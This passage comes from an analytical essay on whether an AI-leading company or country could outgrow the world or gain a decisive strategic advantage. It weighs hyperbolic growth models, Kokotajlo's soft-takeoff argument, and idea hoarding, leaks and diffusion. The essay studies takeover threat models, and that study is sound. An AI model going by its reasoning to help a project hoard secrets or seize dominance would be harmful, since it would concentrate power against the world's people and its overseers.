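The third column assumes weaker increasing returns. The growth rate then rises with the square root of output, so an economy has to be four times as large to grow twice as fast. The difference between the reciprocals of the square roots of the two outputs now stays constant, and a leader at 60 percent has to reach about 950 times today's world output. Weaker returns make size matter less and a higher k matter more. A leader with three times the others' k would need only a little over 10 percent of world output to win, and a company of Anthropic's size would need a k about 44 times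 as high instead of 1,900.

These distances matter because the Earth's energy and land are limited. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to rise about a thousandfold. They also estimate that 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometers are built up, which leaves room for a 67-fold increase. If energy and land use rose in proportion to output, a leader with 70 percent of world output could reach 99 percent before either ran out. A leader at 60 percent would run out of land before reaching 99 percent, and one at 51 percent would run out of both. In practice, economies learn to produce more from the same land and energy, and resources in space would raise the limits further.

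A leader with less than 99 percent of world output might still be dominant. The last column of the table shows that a leader starting at 60 percent would have 98 percent by the time world output had grown 67-fold. One starting at 50.5 percent would have three quarters. That is a commanding position, but the others would together have an economy about seventeen times the size of today's world economy.

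The constant divided by k is the number of years by which the others trail the leader, and that number never changes. In the example with a k of 0.05, it is almost seventeen years. A footnote to Forethought's essay gives a simpler calculation with a similar result. A leader with 1.5 times its rival's output is fourteen years ahead at 3 percent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, fourteen years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

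The footnote is right only if growth settles at one doubling every two years and stays there for fourteen years. Under hyperbolic growth, a leader that starts with 60 percent of world output has only about 85 percent when its output first doubles that fast, and it reaches 99 percent when its output is doubling about once a month. If growth settled at a steady pace, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's would also stop widening after those fourteen years.

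### Getting past half

No country produces a majority of world output today. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly gain a majority by leading in AI. It cites the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent.

In its footnotes, Forethought applies the eightfold rise to the ratio between the United States' output and everyone else's, because eight times a 25 percent share would be 200 percent. The American ratio would rise from 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, which is a 73 percent share. China, which the footnote puts at 20 percent, would move from a ratio of 1 to 4 to one of 8 to 4, or two thirds. The arithmetic is correct, and it leaves some margin, because the American ratio only has to triple for the country to reach half.

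The historical precedent, Britain, is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, but some of that rise came before industrialization, which is usually dated from about 1750. And although Britain led industrialization, it never came close to producing half of world output. An economy that produces 1 percent can grow eightfold relative to the others by taking a small part of their markets, but one that already produces 25 percent would have to outproduce all the others combined.

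The American starting share also depends on the measure used, and is only about 15 percent at purchasing power parity. From there, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would have to rise almost sixfold for the United States to reach half of world output, and an eightfold rise would bring it to 58 percent. Market exchange rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, such as chip-making machines. Purchasing power parity comes closer to measuring the quantity of things a country produces, which matters more once it has stopped trading.

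A bloc could skip this step, since Forethought counts the United States and its allies as already above half. Its footnote lists the United States at 25 percent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, the United Kingdom at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, which add up to 50.5 percent. Adding South Korea and a few others would widen the margin a little, but a bloc with 50.5 percent is in the first row of the table, with a 2,450-fold expansion ahead of it, and would lose its majority if Canada left. The bloc would also need a lead in AI, because its size gives it almost no advantage in speed.

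### What cutting off trade would cost

The model treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different things, and no country makes all of them. Forethought gives the example of semiconductors, where companies in many countries carry out essential steps of production. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make more advanced chips.

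Forethought replies that a leader could survive the loss. If the United States had more than half of world output and suddenly stopped trading, every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half, because every country would lose the same proportion. The threat to stop trading might be enough, since other countries would also want to avoid the loss and might accept terms that let the United States keep pulling ahead. Forethought considers it especially plausible that the United States could instead separate gradually, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly for a while.

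The two sides may not lose equal proportions of their output, though. A leader with 60 percent of world output drops to half if its output shrinks by 1.5 times the factor for the others, for example if its own falls to a third and theirs to a half. With a narrower majority, a smaller difference would be enough. Which side would lose more depends on what each supplies. The others would lose access to the leader's AI, while the leader would lose the machines, materials and skilled workers of most of the world's countries.

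Forethought also expects the loss to be brief, since an economy that doubles every year or every week would soon recover. Making up a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings, which is about nineteen months if the economy doubles every year, eleven days if it doubles every week, and 37 years at today's 3 percent growth. Under hyperbolic growth, recovery takes longer, because an economy cut to a third of its size also grows a third as fast. So the reply works for a leader that cuts its ties after growth has become extremely rapid, but by then its rivals may have copied much of what made it the leader.

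### Fifty-one people, then twenty-six

If a bare majority can outgrow everyone else, a bare majority of that group can then outgrow the rest of it. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the first bloc might foresee this and refuse, preferring a world in which no group outgrows another.

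Forethought gives four reasons why people might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as coup leaders do when they set an example that others could follow against them. An ideology such as democracy might unite them against outsiders without giving any smaller group a reason to break away. AI might let them credibly promise never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government would stop half of its economy from seceding. Forethought finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing. The one based on government is stronger, because people who share an ideology have often quarreled over what it requires. The same reasoning applies to a company or a state program, whose management can forbid its divisions to leave.

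A further reason, suggested by the table, is that narrow splits are so slow that physical limits would probably intervene before a second one was complete. The first split, 51 against 49, would bring the majority to 99 percent only after the economy had grown more than a thousandfold. The second, 26 against 25, would need another thousandfold growth, taking the economy to more than a million times its present size. A bloc would have more to fear from a lopsided split, in which 40 of the 51 turned on the other 11.

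### Whether growth would accelerate at all

This argument assumes that growth becomes superexponential. Davidson's 2021 report gives historical reasons to take this seriously. The world economy's growth rate first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second about five hundred. Davidson also cites a curve, fitted by his colleague David Roodman to 12,000 years of data, that implies infinite output by 2047.

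Hyperbolic growth curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has been falling since.

Davidson thinks the old pattern broke down because higher output stopped leading to a larger population. Before about 1880, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas and so raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady 2 percent or so since about 1900. AI that could do all the work people do would restore the loop, because an economy can build more robots and computers whenever it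 has more output. Davidson put the probability of growth above 30 percent a year this century at more than 10 percent, and at more than a third if AI of this kind arrives.

Some evidence on whether large economies outgrow small ones comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Ranking the regions by initial population gives exactly the same order as ranking them by level of technology in 1500, a match that would occur by chance once in 120 times. But five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The regions were also cut off from one another's ideas, and no country today is nearly as isolated.

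Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition for acceleration more exactly. Let output be Y = AK^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital (including the AI that replaces workers) and β measures how much output rises as capital grows. Technology improves with research spending, and λ/φ measures how strongly it responds after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Given existing estimates of how fast ideas are getting harder to find, β only has to exceed 0.68. The usual assumption is that β is about 1, since two identical factories produce twice as much as one. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 at about even.

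These estimates make acceleration likely in a fully automated economy, but they also imply that the leader's share of output would rise slowly. If β is 1, the sum is about 1.32, well below the exponent of 2 in Forethought's hyperbola. With an exponent of 1.32, a leader starting with 60 percent of world output would have to grow to more than ten thousand times today's world output to reach 99 percent. When world output had risen 67-fold, the leader would have about 81 percent.

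Growth can also be fast without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument for explosive growth does not depend on increasing returns. They find that if investment can produce AI workers as well as machines, growth could exceed 30 percent a year even without technological progress. This growth would be exponential, with a high but constant rate, so a leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent at the end. Evidence that AI will make economies grow very quickly is therefore not always evidence for a growth race that a leader would win with half of world output.

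### Weak links

Many economists doubt that growth will accelerate much. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that average growth in income per head up to 2100 would stay below 5 percent a year. The researchers showed them twentieth-century data and did not ask about advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work. Economists who have studied automation in detail give a better reason for doubt.

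Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that tasks depend on one another. If a product needs two tasks and neither can replace the other, doing more of one soon stops helping. For example, suppose output is 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of the two tasks. If both are 2, output is 1. If a becomes infinite, output rises only to 2, because b limits it. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They build a model in which production and research both consist of many complementary tasks, and they calibrate it to American data going back to 1950.

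Their history supports the idea that automation matters. Had firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Their forecast is much more cautious. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and it measures which tasks firms automated by asking ChatGPT, an approach the two economists call "heroic".

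Even so, growth accelerates in both of their scenarios, so the disagreement with Davidson is over pace, which matters a great deal in a growth race. If a leader with 60 percent of world output grew at 2.5 percent a year for fifty years while everybody else grew at 2 percent, its share would rise only to 66 percent. At growth rates like these, having more than half of world output would help a leader very little for generations.

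Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, so the large gains come late. The commentator Bayesian Investor, replying to a talk by Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), says that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

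Some physical tasks and the checking of AI's work by people are two weak links that might last. The economist Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when each extra unit of it becomes worth more without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and that machines may never do them at any finite cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI carries out 99 percent of tasks, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight will prevent a singularity.

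Tasks that machines cannot do may well prevent infinite growth, but they leave room for a great deal of finite growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output rises if machines do nearly unlimited amounts of some tasks and people move to the rest. If 1 percent of tasks remain for people and each is strictly essential, output still rises a hundredfold, because everyone now works on that 1 percent. This optimistically assumes that a farmer or a driver could learn to check an AI's work, but it shows that growth limited by a bottleneck can still bring a larger change than the industrial revolution.

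A jump like that could also produce a majority of world output without a growth race. In Erdil and Besiroglu's less favorable case, people still do a quarter of tasks and tasks combine poorly, but output rises eightfold. If only the United States made the jump, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it about 73 percent of world output, which matches Forethought's figure. The majority would last only until other countries automated the same tasks, since one-time gains do not grow with the size of the economy.

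The best recent argument against the weak-link view is that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti's weak links also eventually disappear in the scenario where the economy behaves like the computer industry. Much therefore depends on whether machines learn the remaining tasks over a few years or over most of a century. Past automation is a doubtful guide to that pace if AI can help automate the remaining work.

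The race that Forethought describes would need more than software to start. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

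## How shared ideas shrink a leader's advantage

Economies take many of their ideas from one another, although a growth race is easiest to analyze if each uses only its own output and inventions. This borrowing hurts a leader whose discoveries spread, but it helps one that keeps its discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Such a leader can know more than anyone else even if others discovered most of what it knows.

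Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this point to argue that a project could gain such an advantage even if it could not out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world finds 100 new ideas in a year. One project finds ten of them and keeps them secret, and everyone else publishes the other 90. The project can then use all 100 ideas despite finding only ten, while the rest of the world can use only 90.

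### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo considers a "soft" takeoff, which he takes to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to run ten to a hundred times as fast. To estimate how far ahead a country once had to be to conquer everyone else, he uses the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and he thinks that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He concludes that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at several points in the past three centuries, though no country ever got that far ahead. If progress becomes ten to a hundred times as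 fast, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months.

Kokotajlo's ratings are guesses, and he says he is not a historian. His comparison is too favorable to the country moved thirty years into the past, because that country would also lose its foreign suppliers. But small, technically advanced countries conquered much larger ones in the colonial period, which fits his general claim fairly well.

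Leads of four months to three years are common in technology, so the remaining question is whether a project could keep one for several years. Kokotajlo thought it could. He expected leaks and spying to be only slightly more common than now, because they depend on people, who would still work at human speed in human organizations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He also thought investors would tolerate secrecy, since DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs illegally smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but one company can keep secrets much more easily than an entire economy, and it would only have to do so for a few years.

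In the scenario Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The leader starts a year ahead of the next project, and leaks and sales cut this lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at a speed-up of ten to a hundred times they equal only 5 to 50 years. He put the chance that a soft takeoff would give a single project or AI a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

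### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries the leader has that its rival lacks, while a lead in time is how long the rival will need to learn as much as the leader knows now.

He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp onto a highway. If the first car sets off three seconds before the second, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows. At an acceleration of 3 meters per second squared, the first car is 13.5 meters ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 meters ahead seven seconds later. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays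 the same.

Kokotajlo thinks it more realistic that the leader finds, say, 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. This is like a race between two cars in which 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

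Suppose the leader knows all of the world's 1,000 ideas, that total grows by 5 percent a year, and the leader is three years ahead. Everyone else knows 864 of the ideas, and the other 136 are private to the leader. If AI then speeds up discovery everywhere, so that the total grows tenfold a year, and the leader finds 10 percent of the new ideas, the others need only about three weeks to reach 1,000. The three-year lead has shrunk to three weeks without any leak or theft. After a year of this growth, the leader has 1,036 private ideas, but its lead is only 17 days.

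Kokotajlo therefore judged that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. One reader replied that the mistake affected only the margins of the argument. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage, but he now thought a strong force automatically works against one whenever many projects share in the progress. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks would not speed up as much as AI research.

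### From a share of ideas to a lead in time

Kokotajlo does not calculate how long the leader's advantage would last. The formula below extends his model, but the formula and the figures derived from it are not his.

Let the world's total stock of ideas grow at a steady rate g. The leader finds a share s of all new ideas, hoards them, and uses everything the others publish. Everyone else publishes every discovery and knows only the public ideas. After a while the ideas that existed at the start hardly matter, and the public ideas make up a fraction 1 − s of the total. The others will know as much as the leader knows now once the public stock has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − s). At rate g, this takes

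lead in time = ln(1/(1 − s)) / g

The total doubles every ln(2)/g years, so a leader that finds half of all new ideas is exactly one doubling time ahead.

| Leader's share of new ideas | Ideas the leader has for each one the others have | Lead in doubling times | Lead if discovery grows tenfold a year | Lead if discovery grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.15 | 17 days | 3.6 years |
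| 30% | 1.43 | 0.5 | 8 weeks | 12 years |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 16 weeks | 23 years |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 31 weeks | 47 years |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 1 year | 78 years |

Faster discovery shortens the leader's advantage in days but doesn't change it when measured in doublings of knowledge. At any speed, a leader with 30 percent of new ideas knows 1.43 times as much as everyone else. A reader of the review asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas. He answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He thought a good test would be whether the lead in years needed for a decisive advantage had fallen in proportion to the rise in the yearly output of ideas.

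If the lead in doublings is what matters, a speed-up makes no difference to a leader whose share of discoveries stays the same. But it hurts a leader that needs calendar time to use its advantage. An army takes weeks to move and a factory takes months to build, so a project that is eight weeks ahead may see its rivals match its designs before it has built anything from them.

### Whether 30 percent would be enough

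In the review, Kokotajlo imagines an uneven takeoff in which 30 percent of the strategically relevant research progress happens inside one company. If this were so at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks, it would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He gives no calculation. (The estimate is about a share of research, unlike his 2019 figure, which was a probability.)

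A 30 percent share of discoveries looks too low by Kokotajlo's own historical standard of a thirty-year lead. It equals half a doubling of knowledge, which is 12 years of progress if knowledge grows 3 percent a year and 18 years if it grows 2 percent. A thirty-year lead would take a share of about 59 percent at 3 percent growth, or 45 percent at 2 percent. Both figures are close to the half of world output that a leader needs in a growth race, though they come from a different calculation and concern discoveries rather than output. But thirty years is not a minimum, since the fleets in Kokotajlo's own naval example were obsolete in ten.

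His model also has a feature that the formula leaves out. He assumes that a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, so a leader with more ideas gets more out of each researcher. Let e be the leader's share of the world's research effort. Once the ratio of private to public ideas settles, the leader's discoveries are proportional to e, and everyone else's to (1 − e)(1 − s), because they work with fewer ideas. Setting s equal to the leader's fraction of the sum gives

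s = e / (1 − e)

as long as e is less than one half. A project with 10 percent of the effort ends up with 11 percent of the discoveries. With 30 percent it ends up with 43 percent, and with 40 percent it ends up with 67 percent. With half of the effort or more, its share climbs toward 100 percent and its lead grows without limit.

If Kokotajlo's 30 percent is a share of effort, the lead settles at 0.8 of a doubling. That equals 19 years of growth at 3 percent a year, or 28 years at 2 percent, which is close to his thirty-year standard. His estimate is therefore defensible, but only if nothing leaks and discovery speeds up in proportion to the number of ideas known. Many economists think ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which would weaken this effect.

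A company's share also depends on which research counts as relevant. One company might do 30 percent of the research on a technology that decides who prevails, though none could do 30 percent of all the world's research.

### Rivals with secrets of their own

The formula unrealistically assumes that only the leader keeps ideas secret. Suppose that the leader keeps 30 percent of new ideas secret, its rivals together keep 40 percent secret, and the remaining 30 percent are public. The leader can use 60 percent of the new ideas. Any single rival can use far fewer, so the leader's advantage over each of them is larger than the formula implies. But if the rivals pooled their secrets, they could use 70 percent, more than the leader. A leader knows more than the rest of the world combined only if it keeps more ideas secret than all the others do together.

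The others might go further and cut the leader off from everything they publish. The leader would then have only its own share s against their 1 − s, so it would need to make more than half of all discoveries. The share a project needs therefore depends on how much of the others' work it can see. If they publish everything, any share gives it some lead.

In 2019, Kokotajlo doubted that coalitions would work well in AI, because he thought AI research depends much more on a few gifted people talking face to face than on millions of transactions of the kind an embargo can stop. This objection will matter less if AI systems do the research, since coalition members could send one another code and results in seconds. He also pointed out that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. That is correct, but a coalition of most of the world's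 developers and governments is very different from the single small project that Hanson was arguing about.

Secrecy also becomes harder to fund as growth speeds up. In an economy that grows tenfold a year, money raised from investors in January buys only about a tenth as large a share of the world's research inputs by December. DeepMind could lose money for years because the economy was growing slowly. A project in a fast takeoff would probably have to keep selling something, such as access to its model.

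Ideas also differ in value, though the formula weights them equally. A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread over many abilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important ability. The reader expected progress in each field to be fast at first and then slow as the easy discoveries ran out, so projects that started in different fields would end up with different strengths. A project with 10 percent of all new ideas could in principle hold nearly all the ideas in one field. If that field were, say, breaking into computer networks, the project's average lead of 17 days would be a poor measure of the danger.

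### How much growth comes from other people's research

Kokotajlo's split of 90 percent public ideas and 10 percent private ones was an illustration, but economists who measure how technology spreads between countries have found similar proportions. Wolfgang Keller reported in his survey *International Technology Diffusion* (2004) that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries.

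The countries that do most of the research rely less on ideas from abroad. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, in *International Technology Diffusion: Theory and Measurement* (1999), fitted a model to data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies. They estimated that research done abroad is about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five. Ideas therefore cross borders easily but lose some of their effect, and a country that does a large part of the world's research gets more from that research than others do.

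*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators captured about 2 percent of the total value of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest, largely through lower prices. This is limited evidence for the diffusion of know-how, because a customer who pays less for a product has not learned how to make it. An AI company could pass on 98 percent of the value of its models to users and still be the only one that knew how to build them.

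Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen came closer to measuring what rivals learn. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), they separated the benefit a firm's research brings to others working on similar technology from the harm it does to competitors by taking their sales. They found that the return on research to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

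All these estimates describe economies in which most companies patented, published and sold what they found. They are a reasonable guide to how ideas spread when nobody makes an unusual effort to contain them, but a poor guide to how much a project could keep secret if secrecy were its main aim.

### How AI methods leave a company

Some AI methods spread because companies advertise them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it spent more computing power on each answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, because other developers now knew the approach worked and roughly what to aim for. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

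Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its code, through distillation, which means training another model on its output. Any company that sells access to its model over the internet gives customers the output they need for this, though it can forbid distillation in its terms and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Distillation transfers abilities better than the methods behind them, so a copier may still need output from the leader's next model to get the next improvement.

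Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which saves a rival from repeating expensive mistakes. Spies can steal documents or the finished model. Kokotajlo's example of the atomic bomb suggests that theft shortens a rival's path, but the rival still needs skilled people and materials. However, a model file contains most of what its developer has achieved, and a thief with enough computers can run it right away, whereas a bomb still had to be built from its blueprint.

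Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The top place in its index of overall ability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the median top-ranked model held first place for about seven weeks.

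These figures may make leaders look weaker than they are. Epoch compares models by their public scores, and some open-weight developers seem to tune their models to public tests. The analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. A company could lose the top place in a public ranking while keeping a better model for its own researchers, as a hoarding project would.

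### Whether copying would keep pace

In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson says he is most uncertain about diffusion, but he expects a lot of it by default. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign owners, such as those in Germany. Robots built abroad could build more robots, and each generation would start out as widely spread as the last. An American ban on such sales would cost the companies much of their revenue and might let Chinese competitors take the market. A government could hardly stop foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart to learn how it works.

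Davidson leaves open whether companies could stop foreign customers from copying their technology by instructing their AIs not to help. If the best AI refused and the copiers had only human engineers, owning a robot would be much less useful for copying it.

Kokotajlo replies to Davidson that if AI makes progress a hundred times as fast, engineers without comparable AI will still take months or years to understand a new product, and by then it will be obsolete. He also expects far fewer leaks once AIs do the research, because few or no people would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a research staff of AIs, and it should be easier to keep AIs quiet than to keep a whole industry of people quiet. He adds that the project with the best AI would also be the hardest to hack.

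Part of this dispute comes down to one quantity, which a small change to the share-to-lead formula brings out. Suppose that every idea the leader hoards becomes public after L years, through leaks, theft or independent rediscovery. The lead is then

lead in time = ln(1/(1 − s + s·e^(−gL))) / g

and it can never be longer than L. The table takes a leader with 30 percent of new ideas and sets L at four months, which borrows Epoch's figure as a rough guess, since that figure measures whole models and not single ideas.

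| Growth of discovery | Lead if nothing leaks | Lead if secrets last four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12 years | 5 weeks |
| Tenfold a year | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Thousandfold a year | 19 days | 17 days |

In a slowly growing world, a leak after four months erases almost all of the lead. When discovery grows a thousandfold a year, the same leak hardly matters, because the secret is out of date by the time it leaks. This supports Kokotajlo's view, provided that L stays the same as discovery speeds up.

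Davidson sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, which is usually easier because the copier starts with clues such as a finished product or a published result. If L shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, leaks take away the same fraction of the lead at any speed. He also thinks that most diffusion happens through selling and publishing and only a small part through spies and hackers, so ending human spying would close only a minor channel.

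Whether L shrinks depends on how good the copiers' AI is. For example, unaided engineers might need two years to reverse-engineer a machine, while the leader's research runs a hundred times as fast as unaided human research. If the copiers have no useful AI, the leader makes two hundred years of ordinary progress before they finish. If their AI makes them ten times as fast, they need about ten weeks, and the leader makes twenty years of progress. If they are as fast as the leader, they need about a week, and the leader makes two years of progress. Kokotajlo has the first or second case in mind, and Davidson something nearer the third.

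Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for research methods that never leave the leader's computers, when its AI is well ahead of everyone else's, while Davidson's is strongest for physical products made and used around the world, in a market with several AI suppliers of similar quality. A single company could coordinate better than a country, which would help it refuse risky sales, but it would also depend more on those sales for its income. And if its nearest rivals were only a few months behind, they could shorten L by using their own AI to copy it, however well the company guarded against human spies.

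## Whether AI lets one project do most of the world's research

Even a project that keeps all its secrets has to make a large share of the world's discoveries before it is far ahead of everyone else combined. By the standards Kokotajlo used, that share is between a third and a half. No organization has ever done that much of the world's research. Scientists take some twenty-five years to raise and educate, each can work in only one place at a time, and the best of them have many different employers. A rich company can hire some of them away from its rivals, but it cannot make more of them. With AI, it could add as many researchers as it had chips to run. That might give one project most of the world's research, or it might increase everyone's research and leave each project's share unchanged.

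### Bostrom's crossover and civilization baseline

A project could pass Bostrom's crossover long before it reaches his civilization baseline. It passes the crossover when its AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and it reaches the baseline when the system matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. A modest system that did most of the work on its own successor would be past the crossover but might still add almost nothing to the world's research.

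It is also unclear who should get credit for improvements when judging whether a system has reached the crossover. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a project's AI does all of the project's research, but nine tenths of the ideas it uses come from other people's publications. If the credit goes to the people who published the ideas, most of the improvement still comes from outsiders and the system has not reached the crossover. If it goes to the AI for finding and applying them, the system passed the crossover some time ago. So a company whose AI does nearly all its in-house research may still depend heavily on outside research.

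As Hanson pointed out, Bostrom's graph shows the baseline as a flat line, although everyone else's tools may be improving too. If a system reaches the baseline after AI has made everyone else ten times as productive, it does one eleventh of the world's research, or 9 percent, and would have to reach ten times the baseline to do half. A flat line is a fair approximation if the takeoff lasts a few days, but not if it lasts years.

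### Why AI research could concentrate

Once a developer has trained an AI that does good research, it can run another copy for the price of the chips and electricity. A company can therefore double its AI experts by renting twice as many chips, without having to find human experts and persuade them to move. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, or between five and six per employee. Many of these agents were presumably doing small jobs, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much research they did, but few companies could have hired 30,000 engineers as quickly.

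Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers without new chips. If the developer halves the compute needed to run its model, its existing chips can run twice as many copies, or the same number faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI does all the work of AI research, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Effective training compute has been rising about tenfold a year, so that would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

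In one illustration from Forethought, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts grow to 30 million, each far more capable than any human expert and thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Together they would do 3.6 billion years of thinking in a calendar year, about as much as if the entire human workforce did research. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The figure also counts only thinking, while results may depend on experiments that take time and chips.

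Every developer can copy its model and rent more chips, so copying concentrates research in one project only if that project has a much better model or many more chips than the others.

### What became of Hanson's modules

Hanson's premise that ability consists of thousands of modules, each needing its own improvement, has held up poorly. Developers now train one large network on text, code and images, and it can translate, write programs, summarize legal documents and solve mathematical problems without anyone having designed a separate part for each task.

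The best evidence against the premise is that many abilities improve together at a regular rate as training compute grows. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that this score has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Their figure implies a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute. If every skill needed its own long effort, one input would not raise such a broad score so steadily. But the tests favor tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the index is weaker evidence about skills such as running a laboratory or managing people.

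During the 2008 debate, Hanson thought well of Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. That approach makes sense if minds consist of a great deal of separate content, as he thought. General-purpose models overtook Cyc without using its database.

Language models did need the content, but they learned it from text that billions of people had already written. A small project could therefore acquire thousands of abilities without inventing them, which Hanson had thought impossible. But its rivals could train on most of the same text, so this gave no project a lasting advantage.

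Other parts of his view have held up well. He said that most software advances come only after hardware gets cheaper. The current era of AI began around 2012, when researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips that were powerful enough to make an old method work. He also expected AI designs to converge, so that an improvement to one system would help others. Nearly all the leading models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and a better way of training one usually works on the rest.

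### How lumpy progress has been

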